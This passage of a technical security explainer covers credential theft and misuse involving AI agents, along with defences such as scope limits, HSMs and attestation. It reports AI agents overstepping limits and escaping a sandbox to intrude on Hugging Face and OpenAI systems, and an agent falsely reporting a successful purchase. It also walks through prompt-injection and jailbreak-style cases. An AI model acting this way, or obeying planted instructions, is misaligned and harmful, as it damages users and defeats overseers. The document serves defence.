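The runtime's record of outgoing requests shows the address that received a stolen password. The agent's own report is much less reliable. In another of Meller's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a user's card details to a fake shop and then reported a successful purchase at a good price.

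Attackers also publish fake tools. Many genuine MCP servers ask for an API key during setup, so users have little reason to be suspicious when a fake one does the same. Pogorelec reports that a campaign called FakeGit used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a new task, to get into public directories of AI tools. Installing one puts the attacker's software on the user's machine, so the attacker doesn't need to manipulate a model.

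### Malicious packages: the s1ngularity attack

Attackers can reach far more machines by adding malware to a package that people already use. In August 2025, an attacker compromised Nx, a build tool with millions of weekly downloads. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* explains that the attacker used a vulnerable GitHub Actions job to steal the token the Nx project used to publish to npm. They then used the token to release malicious versions of several Nx packages, which ran malware on the computers of people who installed them.

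The malware ran with the user's own permissions and collected environment variables, GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallet files. It then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository in their account, with "s1ngularity-repository" in its name, and uploaded the secrets there, lightly disguised. The attacker could download them without running a server, but so could anyone else who found the repository.

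GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 different credentials in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half still worked when it checked. Its summary gives 1,079 as the number of developer systems, and others have repeated that figure. The number of systems was probably a little lower, since Wiz found that some users had several repositories after the malware ran more than once.

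The malware also tried to get victims' command-line AI assistants (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) to list files that might contain something valuable, starting them in modes meant to skip the usual requests for approval. An AI assistant can search more flexibly than a fixed script, and security software is less likely to recognize the search as malware.

In practice the assistants added little to the attack. GitGuardian found that the malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems but that only 95 of those systems produced the list. Some tools had no working login or no credit left. According to Wiz, Claude refused in almost a quarter of cases, and almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because it could search only the current project's folder by default. The attacker rewrote the request twice during the attack, and a version that claimed to come from an authorized security test led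 to more refusals.

Wiz examined about 20,000 files that the malware took with the assistants' help and found fewer than 100 different working secrets in them, compared with over 2,000 in the whole leak. The malware found far more by reading the usual files and variables directly. The assistants' refusals are encouraging, but they protected only what the malware could not find by itself.

In the second stage, which began on 28 August, the attacker used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. That is nearly five times the total number of credentials stolen in the first stage.

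GitHub's audit log records the creation of a repository, so a company could search the log for the telltale name. It could also look for a single user copying many repositories in a short time. But the malware often created the repository in a developer's personal account, which the employer's log does not cover. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations affected by the attack, and the vast majority had not known about it. More than 24 hours after GitHub removed the first repositories, almost 90% of the GitHub tokens they had contained still worked.

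### The Shai-Hulud worm

The Nx attacker stole one project's publishing token by hand. A few weeks later, in September 2025, Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads on its own), automated that step. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported that the worm had compromised over 500 packages.

When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for GitHub tokens and for keys to the three largest cloud services. It sent what it found to the attacker and also uploaded it to a public repository named Shai-Hulud. NCSC NZ's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) describes how the worm then logged in to npm as that developer. It added itself to other packages the developer maintained and published them, exposing everyone who installed them. CERT/CC's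 *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) notes that the victims included packages from the security company CrowdStrike.

The loop depends on long-lived tokens for publishing packages that work from any machine, which Ganesan identifies as the root cause. Being careful about which packages to trust helps only a little, because the infected versions came from the real maintainers' accounts.

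A second wave followed later that year. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) reports that it exposed 400,000 secrets in about 30,000 GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's count was far lower, probably because Xcitium's figure includes duplicates and strings that only look like secrets. Xcitium also cites Wiz's finding that more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked in early December.

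If the release agent's build downloads an infected package, the worm can read all three credentials the agent starts with. It can use the registry publishing token to release an infected version of the company's package to customers. The token covers only that package, so the worm can't use it to infect others. The registry would record a normal release with a valid token, so the most useful trace would be a version that no developer requested.

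Newer malware targets build servers and AI assistants. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes DUSTMAKER, a credential stealer designed for automated build systems that the criminal group TeamPCP has used since April 2026. The group places it in packages on public registries. The malware also tampers with the workspaces of AI coding assistants and uses prompt injection to avoid detection.

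### Attackers' own agents

Attackers now use agents to collect credentials too. The Hacker News and SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* both describe a 2026 campaign that Google's threat intelligence group investigated. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into one organization's cloud systems and assembled a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The agents had ready-made playbooks for scanning other systems and harvesting credentials, and they compromised thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours.

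No human operator had to fix errors or switch network addresses while the agents worked. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim organization's addresses. That made it hard for the owners of the stolen credentials to spot the attack from connection logs alone, but the first victim could have noticed an unexplained rise in outgoing connections.

This campaign used a familiar kind of theft but carried it out faster, and most owners respond too slowly to keep up. METR took three weeks to notice that its key had been stolen, and most of the GitHub tokens from the Nx attack stayed valid for at least a day after the repositories that exposed them were removed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports another campaign that lasted ten days.

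### Theft and misuse in place

Misuse in place is when an attacker steers an agent into using its credentials on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker does not need to steal them. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with an agent connected to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server.

The user in the demonstration had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, so the researchers filed one that contained instructions to the agent. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent followed the planted instructions and copied data from the private repositories into a pull request in the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

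The token never left the user's machine. The agent used it for actions the token permitted, and the MCP server worked as designed. Encrypting the token, moving it to a secrets manager or binding it to a key in hardware would not have helped, because the runtime would still have attached valid proof to each request. The application asks the user to confirm each action by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose to allow everything and stop watching.

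Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, says the case combined three conditions: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. An agent missing any one of these could not have leaked the data this way. Ganesan blames the token's scope, since a single token covered every repository the user could reach. Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and enforcing a limit of one repository per session.

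Countermeasures often work against only one of the two problems:

| Countermeasure | Attacker has copied the credential | Attacker is steering the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Require a signature from a key in hardware | The copy does not work elsewhere | No effect, because the runtime can still get signatures |
| Stop the agent | No effect on the copy | The misuse ends |
| Narrow the credential's scope | The thief can do less | The agent can do less |
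| Revoke the credential | The copy stops working | The misuse ends, unless the agent can obtain a new credential |

Comment and Control and the GitHub MCP case both began with a stranger's text on GitHub, but only the first was credential theft, because the agent gave away a key that the attacker could use anywhere. The GitHub MCP case was misuse in place. The agent gave away information, and the attacker could get more only by steering it again. The extra file that an attacker could use a bug report to add to the release agent's package would also be misuse in place, and it would harm the company's customers even if every credential stayed secret.

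Filters that search for secrets have the same limitation. GitHub (2025) later added a check to its MCP server that looks for credentials in an agent's exchanges with public repositories. The check may well catch an agent that tries to post a token, but it would probably have missed the data in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because a salary or the name of a private project does not look like a credential.

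Misuse in place is also harder to find in the logs, because the key is used on the usual machine during a task the user requested. A stolen key, by contrast, may be used from an unfamiliar address or at an odd hour. To detect misuse in place, an investigator has to look at the order of the agent's actions. In the GitHub MCP case, the warning sign was that the agent read a stranger's issue, then opened private repositories unrelated to the user's request, and then published something.

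## How far a theft reaches when the agent can obtain new credentials

A thief who copies the release agent's three starting credentials can use the workload key to get more, and can use some of those to get others. To estimate the damage from a theft, the company has to count everything the thief could reach with the stolen credentials, directly or through new ones, and work out how long the thief could keep using it.

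### Calculating the reachable set

The reachable set is the set of all credentials that a thief can use or obtain, step by step, from those first stolen. The company can calculate it from the "Can obtain" column of its inventory:

1. List the stolen credentials.
2. Add every credential that someone holding the listed ones could obtain.
3. Repeat step 2 with the longer list until it adds nothing.

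Let S₀ be the set of stolen credentials and N(S) the set of all credentials that a holder of S can obtain in one step. Each round gives Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ N(Sₖ), and the reachable set is the first Sₖ for which Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ. No round removes credentials, so the order in which the thief obtains them doesn't change the final set.

For the release agent, with its workload key in an ordinary file, the calculation runs as follows:

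| Round | Newly reachable | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Workload key, code-host token, registry publishing token | 3 |
| 1 | Database password, cloud deployment role, chat token | 6 |
| 2 | Token-signing key | 7 |
| 3 | Access tokens for 20 internal services | 27 |
| 4 | Nothing | 27 |

A signing key can produce any number of tokens, so the table counts one token for each service that would accept them. The total stays at 27 only if none of the 20 services gives out further credentials. If one of them were an internal password store, the total would keep rising.

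The company can also run the calculation on each credential separately to find out which matters most. The code-host token and the registry token cannot be used to obtain other credentials, so each has a reachable set of one. The workload key alone reaches 25. The calculation also shows which permissions are worth removing. If the deployment role could not read the signing key, the total would fall from 27 to 6.

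The count measures how far a theft spreads, which is only loosely related to how much harm it does. A chat token that can post in one channel counts as much as the database password. Some steps also require more than a single credential. For example, a refresh token may work only with the client's own secret, and a database may accept connections only from the company's network. A step that needs a person's approval, as step-up authorization sometimes does, belongs in the calculation only if the attacker could get that approval. An inventory that ignores such conditions makes the reachable set too large, which is safer than making it too small but can lead a company to put its effort in the wrong place.

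A short lifetime protects the company only if the credential expires before a thief uses it to obtain a longer-lived one. A session with the deployment role lasts one hour, but the workload key never expires, so anyone holding that key can open a new session every hour until the company removes the key. A thief who has copied only a deployment session has at most an hour to use it, but a single request in that time is enough to read the signing key, which has no expiry date.

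### Fixed, preloaded and acquiring agents

Whether runtime acquisition makes a theft worse depends on how the company would otherwise have built the agent. It could have built the release agent in three ways:

- A fixed agent holds only the code-host token and the registry token. It can build and publish a package, and people do the rest of the release.
- A preloaded agent does the whole job and receives all five service credentials at the start: the two tokens, the database password, the deployment role and the chat token.
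- An acquiring agent also does the whole job, but starts with the two tokens and the workload key and fetches the other three credentials when it needs them. This is the release agent as the company built it.

The table compares a copy theft at the start of a run with a resident attacker, who can act through the runtime.

| Design | Copy theft at the start | Resident attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 | 2 |
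| Preloaded | 26 | 26 |
| Acquiring, workload key in a file | 27 | 27 |
| Acquiring, workload key that nobody can copy | 2 | 27 |

The preloaded agent loses 26 credentials: its own five, the signing key that the deployment role can read, and tokens for the 20 services. It loses one fewer than the acquiring agent only because it has no workload key.

If the acquiring agent keeps its key in a file, it is no better protected than the preloaded one, because a thief can copy the key and use it to fetch the credentials. If the key is in hardware that signs without releasing it, a thief who copies everything readable at the start gets only two tokens. A resident attacker can still get signatures through the runtime, and so reaches 27.

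Runtime acquisition therefore increases the damage from 2 to 27 compared with a fixed agent. Compared with a preloaded agent, it can reduce what a copy theft yields from 26 to 2, if nobody can copy the key. A company should use fixed agents if it can divide the work to suit them. If the agent has to both deploy software and change a database, the preloaded agent is the fairer comparison.

This benefit is easily lost, because an attacker on the build server doesn't have to stay long. With a few requests, the attacker can copy the database password, the chat token and the signing key, none of which expires. Removing the attacker's software from the server would then end their use of the workload key. They would keep the other credentials, though the copied deployment session would expire within the hour. Malware like that in the Nx attack would run under the agent's account, so a version that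 also requested a signature from the hardware would probably get one.

The benefit also shrinks during a run if the agent keeps every credential it obtains. Suppose the agent's workload key is in hardware and the agent has just opened a deployment session. A thief who copies its memory then gets the two tokens and the session, and through them can reach the signing key and the 20 services, for a total of 24 credentials. Once the agent has also fetched the database password and the chat token, the thief can reach 26, the same number as with the preloaded agent.

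### Permissions that outlast their use

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this build-up, which it calls privilege creep. It divides a task into steps and compares the permissions an agent could use just before each step t (Aₜ) with those the step needs (Pₜ). The task's excess exposure is the sum of |Aₜ \ Pₜ| over all its steps, so an unneeded permission counts once for every step at which it is available.

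Their smallest example has three steps: the agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one permission. They compare three ways of granting them:

- Static Task Scope grants all three permissions at the start and leaves them in place. Two are unneeded at every step, so the excess is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.
- Monotonic On-Demand grants each permission when the agent first needs it and never withdraws it. The excess is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
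- Step Lease grants only what the current step needs and withdraws it afterwards, for an excess of 0.

Static Task Scope corresponds to the preloaded agent, and Monotonic On-Demand corresponds to an acquiring agent that keeps whatever it fetches. On-demand granting halves the excess because no permission is available before it is needed. But by the last step, both agents can still read and configure, though they no longer need to, so an attacker who arrives late in the task finds the same permissions under either policy.

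Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 invented workflows for storage, communication and cloud operations, each with four to seven steps. They added a fourth policy, Full Access, which makes every permission in the domain available throughout. The averages were:

| Policy | Excess exposure | Part left over after use | Permissions still available at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
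| Static Task Scope | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Step Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The replay involved no language model, and most of these figures follow from arithmetic. In a workflow of n steps that each need a different permission, Static Task Scope leaves n − 1 unneeded permissions at every step, or n(n − 1) in total. For workflows of four, five, six and seven steps, the totals are 12, 20, 30 and 42, which average 26. On-demand granting leaves half as many unneeded permissions. The replay confirms that the software counts correctly, which is how Yu and colleagues present it.

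The formula matters more for long tasks because the excess grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. An agent that collects 20 permissions in 20 steps builds up an excess of 190, even with on-demand granting. A real agent would build up somewhat less because it uses some permissions more than once, whereas no permission recurs in the 12 workflows.

All three policies that never withdraw permissions have 13 units left over after use. Choosing a task's permissions more carefully removes the ones it never needs, which make up 91.33 of Full Access's 117.33 units, but only expiry or withdrawal removes permissions the agent has finished with.

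A separate test used a small open model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mail program. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it once with approval and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt arrived after the approved send, containing a request to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs. The message went out in all 9 runs under the three policies that left the sending permission in place, and in none of the 3 under Step Lease, where the permission had already expired. After the refusal, the model still finished the job by archiving the original message.

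This is weak evidence about agents in general because it covers one model, one workflow and one injected text. Each policy had three runs that differed only in their random seed, and the model took the same actions in all three, so the 9 successes are closer to three observations than nine. The result does clearly show that a model can be completely fooled and still do no harm if it no longer has the permission it would need.

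Step Lease also relies on an oracle, a perfect list of what each step needs that the researchers wrote in advance. A real system would have to predict these needs, and would sometimes refuse a necessary action or allow a harmful one. Yu and colleagues therefore describe Step Lease as an upper bound.

They also exclude credential theft, and in their simulator one permission can't lead to another. They note that an audit of a real system would have to check what an agent can reach indirectly as well as what it has been granted. Suppose the company withdraws the release agent's database password, deployment role and chat token as soon as the agent has used them. The excess measured by direct grants nearly disappears, but the reachable set stays at 27 because the agent still has the workload key and can fetch all three again. Expiring grants reduce the reachable set only if the secrets manager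 also refuses to renew them when the current step doesn't require them.

### From a basic credential to richer ones

Verifiable credentials can form the same kind of chain. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, describe a prototype from the Technical University of Berlin in which agents from two organizations have to prove who they are to each other. Each agent has a decentralized identifier, with its public keys in a shared ledger, and obtains its credentials in stages:

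1. The software that deploys a new agent issues it a basic credential, which states little more than that the holder is an agent of this organization.
2. The new agent contacts an issuing agent in the same organization. Each signs with its private key and shows its credentials.
3. The issuing agent gives the new agent a richer credential, which can state its role, its abilities or what it may do.
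4. The new agent stores the richer credential and presents it to agents in the other organization.

Someone who steals the basic credential can use it to obtain every richer credential that the issuing agent would give to its holder. A company might overlook this and treat the basic credential as harmless because it is useless outside the organization, where people cannot look up the public key of the software that signed it.

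The prototype keeps each agent's private key and credentials in ordinary files, for simplicity. A thief who copied those files just after deployment would have almost nothing of value yet, but could sign as the agent and, with a connection to the issuing agent, show the basic credential and ask for a richer one. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues did not test such a theft, but nothing in the procedure distinguishes a thief who has both the key and the credential from the real agent. If the private key were kept in hardware, a thief with only the copied credential would not get past step 2.

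An agent that can issue credentials holds a key equivalent to the release company's token-signing key. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues want future agents to be able to start other agents and give them roles and permissions. Anyone who stole an issuing agent's key could do the same, and other organizations that trust that issuer would accept the resulting credentials.

In the prototype, a prompt listed the steps, and the language model decided when to call the tools that created and checked signatures. The researchers tested OpenAI models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, running each model 100 times on each of two versions of the issuing procedure and 10 times on authentication between organizations. GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run of authentication between organizations and of one version of the issuing procedure. It often failed on the other version, although the prompts for the two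 versions were largely the same.

Most failures were mundane. Agents forgot data they had already received, or logged in successfully and then waited forever instead of asking for the new credential. Sometimes the model omitted or misspelled a required field when copying a credential, so the signature no longer matched. These errors are inconvenient but safe, because a damaged credential doesn't grant access. Ordinary software checked the signatures, so the check worked whatever the model did.

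One failure in more than 800 runs was a security problem. An agent failed to authenticate, but the two models agreed that one-way authentication was enough and went ahead with issuing the credential. The paper does not specify which side failed. If it was the requesting agent, the issuer gave a richer credential to a caller that had not proved its identity. The paper lists being able to switch to one-way authentication as an advantage of letting a model run the procedure, but here the switch broke the rules in the prompt.

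One failure in 800 is a low rate for accidents, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve, because nobody in the experiment tried to persuade the issuer to skip its checks. The models are also old, and newer ones would probably complete more runs. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary software transfer the credentials, while the model decides only when to start an exchange and whether to share a credential. This would keep credentials out of the model's context. In the prototype, each credential passed through that context several times.

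### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the previous section's incidents, this one had agents as the intruders, and nobody stole credentials from them. It is useful here because both companies published detailed accounts of how the agents got from each credential to the next.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might store answers to the test. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found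 about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents left messages for each other on the package server, so a credential that one agent found was soon available to the rest.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the main steps, with times in UTC:

1. On 10 July at 09:41, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens that someone had left in a public dataset. All of them had write access.
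2. On 11 July at 04:38, agents got Hugging Face's own software to disclose secrets. They had uploaded a dataset file that pointed to files on whichever machine processed it. A production server opened the dataset and returned its environment variables, including production credentials. Twenty-six minutes later, these were on the agents' message board.
3. At 16:07 the same day, agents used another flaw to run commands on one of these servers. They collected the temporary credentials that the cloud platform gives each machine, and went on to take full control of a machine.
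4. That evening, they found a private key for the code repositories, a key for the company's virtual private network (VPN), and the secret of a connector that manages access to clusters, which are groups of servers run as one system.
5. Around midnight, they used the connector's secret to list about 54 destinations and gained administrator-level access to a cluster.
6. On 12 July at 09:50, they confirmed that an internal storage service accepted an access token they had forged with a stolen signing key. With such a token they downloaded a 731 MB private file connected to a security test.
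7. At 22:59, they joined an outside machine to the VPN and listed the private code repositories. By 00:50 on 13 July, they were downloading source code.

About 63 hours passed between the discovery of the user tokens and the download of the source code. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running a command on one server to controlling machines in several clusters.

Hugging Face's own timeline supports this account. In its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion also starts with the server's environment variables, and the agents then move into the cluster, the cloud credentials, the internal network and finally the systems that hold the source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, had already reported that the intruder harvested credentials and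 moved between clusters over a weekend.

The accounts differ on how far the connector's secret reached. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that a setup error had placed the connector's account in the most powerful administrator group, so one credential gave full control of several clusters. Breached.company reports that the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to only one connected cluster and a highly privileged program running in another. All three agree that a credential taken from one cluster worked in others.

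#### Where the chain widened

Three kinds of credential did most to spread the intrusion, and the release agent's inventory has a counterpart for each.

Permission to read one store of secrets can give more access than any credential outside it. The largest jump in access came from a single store, which held 136 keys according to Tailscale (2026), Hugging Face's VPN supplier. Breached.company reports that the VPN key and the connector's secret were among them. The release company's secrets manager is a similar store, although someone with the workload key would get only three credentials from it.

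The agents did not need to steal tokens because, as noze points out, they could use the signing key to make valid ones whenever they needed them. The release agent's token-signing key adds 20 services to the reachable set in the same way.

The VPN key was reusable and not tied to a particular machine. Hugging Face had created it to let its automated test machines join the network. According to Tailscale, the agents copied it to outside machines and used it to add 181 nodes, each with the same access as a test machine. noze describes 181 as the number of devices the agents reached, but Tailscale's account is first-hand. Tailscale argues that the key didn't need to exist, because a test machine can prove its identity with a short-lived statement from its cloud provider. Tailscale sells this feature, but the criticism also applies to its own product, which had allowed the long-lived key.

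The intrusion also shows that some steps need two credentials. OpenAI reports that the agents used the VPN to get around network restrictions protecting the code repositories. The repository key would have been much less useful without the VPN key. Hugging Face kept both where one intruder could read them, so the restrictions delayed the agents by only about a day.

#### Where it stopped

Some attempts failed because a credential's permissions were too narrow. One agent had temporary credentials that identified it as a production server, which let it read information about only that server. OpenAI reports that the agent's requests for wider lists and for stored secrets were refused. But according to Breached.company, other agents in the group used credentials of the same kind to request new tokens for a storage program that had wider permissions.

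The agents also obtained passwords for production databases, but Breached.company reports that their attempts to reach the main one timed out because it accepted connections only from approved addresses. An estimate of the agents' reach based only on their credentials would have wrongly included that database. They read a smaller internal database but did not change it.

The damage to customers was small. According to the timeline Schneier quotes, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and the only customer records they read concerned search queries. They could also write to the source code. They opened a draft change that started an automated job, but the change was closed without becoming part of the product. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that the agents may still have had the access to release an altered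 package, even though none was released.

Much of this restraint came from the agents' goal, since they were looking for test answers and had no use for customers' data. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* notes that whenever they sent the cloud provider a destructive command, they used a setting that checks whether the command would work but doesn't run it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with the same credentials could have deleted servers or sold the data, so the reachable set is a better measure of the risk than the harm that followed.

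#### Keys that outlived the intrusion

Related events inside OpenAI show why the lifetime of a stolen key matters. On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign its access tokens, and forged an administrator's token with it. On 19 July, agents based on a different model, which had taken no part in the theft, found the stolen key material in a part of the server that anyone could read, along with code for forging tokens. They made a new administrator's token, and the server accepted it. OpenAI observes that agents able to forge tokens this way had no need to leave software running on the server.

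On the same day, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager. The secrets included master keys for the package server and credentials for the tool that monitors OpenAI's systems for attacks.

To calculate the reachable set after a theft, a company first needs a complete list of what the intruder took. At Hugging Face, the agents had compressed and disguised the data they sent out, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out how the agents had encoded the data.

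## Keeping private keys in hardware

The agents in the July intrusion could forge access tokens because they had copied the keys that signed them. An organization can prevent such copying by keeping a signing key in a device that makes signatures on request and never releases the key. The standard device is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that generates, stores and uses keys. Most laptops contain a small chip that does similar work.

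These devices protect only private keys. A password or API key has to reach the service unchanged, so it needs other protection.

### How a device signs without releasing the key

Cloud providers rent out HSMs through key services, which programs call over the network. Signing with one of them, the AWS Key Management Service (KMS), works as follows:

1. An administrator requests a new key pair. An HSM generates it, and the service gives the administrator the public key and a name for the private key.
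2. The administrator writes a key policy, which lists who may use the key and for which operations.
3. A program that needs a signature sends the service the key's name and the data, or a hash of the data. It authenticates the request with credentials of its own, such as the temporary ones that come with a cloud role.
4. The service checks those credentials against the key policy and refuses the request if the policy does not allow it.
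5. An HSM computes the signature, and the service returns it to the program.

AWS does not let customers export these private keys in plaintext. According to AWS, a key is unencrypted only inside an HSM while in use, and is otherwise kept encrypted in ordinary storage. Customers can import a key they made elsewhere, but they then have to protect any copies that remain outside AWS, so it is safer to let the HSM generate the key.

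The credentials in step 3 are also worth stealing. If they are in a file, a thief can copy them and request signatures from another machine. A key policy can refuse requests from addresses outside the company's network, which forces the thief to work from inside it. AWS warns that this restriction can also stop its own services from using the key on the customer's behalf.

### What a resident attacker can still do

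A key policy controls who may request a signature, but generally not what they sign. The HSM often receives only a hash, so it cannot tell a routine token from one that grants administrator access. An attacker who controls a permitted program can therefore get either one signed.

Resolv, which issues a digital dollar called USR, lost about $25 million this way in March 2026. An agent's runtime with permission to sign would have the same weakness, though no AI agent was involved in this case. Rekt's *Resolv Labs* traces the break-in to a compromised GitHub credential at an outside project where a Resolv contractor had once worked. The attacker then spent days exploring Resolv's cloud systems.

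Resolv kept the key that approved the creation of new USR, its stablecoin, in AWS KMS. CertiK's *Resolv protocol incident analysis* explains that the attacker gained the same access as the service that used this key and could approve any amount, because the program that issued USR enforced a minimum but no maximum. The attacker deposited a few hundred thousand dollars at most and received 80 million USR. The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026) reports that USR briefly fell to $0.025. The attacker did not need to copy the key, and a maximum in the issuing program would have limited the loss.

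An attacker can also keep using signatures after losing access to the key. According to AWS's *Request quotas*, an account can by default make 1,000 elliptic-curve signing and verifying requests a second in each region, so ten minutes of access is enough for 600,000 signatures. If a service accepts whatever expiry date a token contains, the attacker can sign tokens that stay valid for years.

A company can reduce this risk by letting only one small program use the key. Other programs request a token for a specific user and service, and the small program writes the token itself, with a one-hour expiry. The services should also reject any token with a longer lifetime.

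Even without such a program, the HSM makes misuse easier to notice. Someone with a copied key can sign on their own computer and leave no trace, but each request to a key service can produce a log entry. The company can then compare the number of signatures with the number of logins. Once it removes the attacker's access, the attacker can sign nothing new.

### Comparing the options

A company can keep a signing key in several kinds of hardware, or divide it among several machines.

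| Option | Protects against | Speed | Cost | Choose it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated HSMs | Copying, including by someone who opens the device | About 3,000 elliptic-curve signatures a second from two HSMs | $2,380.80 for two HSMs for 31 days | Rules that require sole control; very heavy use |
| Cloud key service | Copying by anyone who breaks into the company | 1,000 requests a second by default | $1 a month per key, plus $0.15 per 10,000 signatures | Most company signing keys |
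| Security chip in a laptop or server | Copying by malware or from a stolen disk | Typically tens to hundreds of milliseconds per signature | Usually comes with the machine | A key that identifies one machine or its agent |
| Trusted execution environment | Access by the host's operating system or the cloud provider's staff | Close to normal processor speed | Usually little beyond the price of the machine | A signing program that has to check what it signs |
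| Threshold signing | The compromise of a single party | Milliseconds of computing plus network delays | Several separately run machines | Keys whose misuse nobody can undo |

AWS recommends at least two dedicated HSMs for production. At its prices, two cost less than its cloud key service only above about 159 million signatures a month, an average of 59 a second. Few companies' agents need that many, so the usual reason to rent dedicated HSMs is a law or contract that forbids sharing them. A pair of the older AWS model makes only about 500 elliptic-curve signatures a second.

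A key service may protect some keys with software instead of an HSM. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists a software-protected key at about $0.06 a month and an elliptic-curve key in an HSM at about $2.50. The software key still never reaches the customer's programs, but its safety depends on the provider's ordinary servers. Google also rents out a single-tenant HSM cluster for $3,500 a month, with no charge per signature.

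#### Security chips

The security chip in a Windows or Linux machine is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and Apple's computers have a similar component called the Secure Enclave. A key made in one of these chips works only on that machine, so malware cannot upload it and use it elsewhere. If the machine breaks, the key is lost, so the company should register a new key for the replacement rather than try to keep a backup.

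#### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a running program, or sometimes a whole virtual machine, from the rest of the computer. The processor keeps other software, even the operating system underneath, from reading the isolated memory. This lets a company protect both the key and the program that decides what to sign.

A key used inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is in the memory of the program that uses it, so a flaw in that program can expose the key. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs by measuring or tampering with the hardware. The company should put a small signing program in the TEE and leave the agent outside, because an agent that runs build commands would bring in code from dozens of outside projects.

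#### Threshold signing

Threshold signing divides a private key into shares so that a minimum number of parties must each contribute to a signature. In a two-of-three arrangement, the key can be the value of a straight line at x = 0. If the key is 7 and the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, the parties receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. One share reveals nothing about the key, because a line through that point can have any value at x = 0, but any two shares determine the line. The first two give the key as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7.

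Two parties can sign with a private key without combining their shares of it. Suppose the key is 7, split into shares of 20 and −13. In a Schnorr signature, one common type, the signer computes r + 7c, where r is a random number used once and c is a hash that depends on the message. To sign jointly, each party picks its own random number, r₁ or r₂. The first sends r₁ + 20c and the second sends r₂ − 13c. These add up to (r₁ + r₂) + 7c, a valid signature, and neither party learns the key. Real systems use numbers more than 70 digits long, do the arithmetic modulo a large prime and add checks against a party that cheats. The parties can also create the shares together, so that the whole key never exists anywhere.

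Splitting a key among several parties protects it only if the parties are independent. If one administrator account controls all three machines, an attacker who steals that account has the whole key. The second party must also check what it is signing, because otherwise an attacker on the first party's machine can request its contribution.

### Attestation

A service that receives a public key cannot tell from the key alone whether the private half is in a chip or in a text file. Attestation provides evidence of this, in the form of a statement about a device that the device itself signs. A typical exchange has four steps:

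1. The service sends a nonce.
2. The device signs a report that contains the nonce. The report may state that the device generated a certain key and will not export it. It may also contain a measurement, which is a hash of the software that the device started.
3. The service checks the signature, using a certificate from the device's manufacturer, and compares any measurement with the value it expects.
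4. If everything matches, the service registers the key or releases a secret to the device.

TPMs, Apple and Android devices and the main kinds of TEE can all produce such reports, but in different formats.

A measurement covers the software that started, not the text the agent has read since. A release agent following instructions in a stranger's bug report has the same measurement as one working normally. Attestation can therefore keep a modified program from getting a key, but it does not detect prompt injection. It also depends on the manufacturer's signing keys, and Ganesan notes that different services could use attestation reports to recognize the same device.

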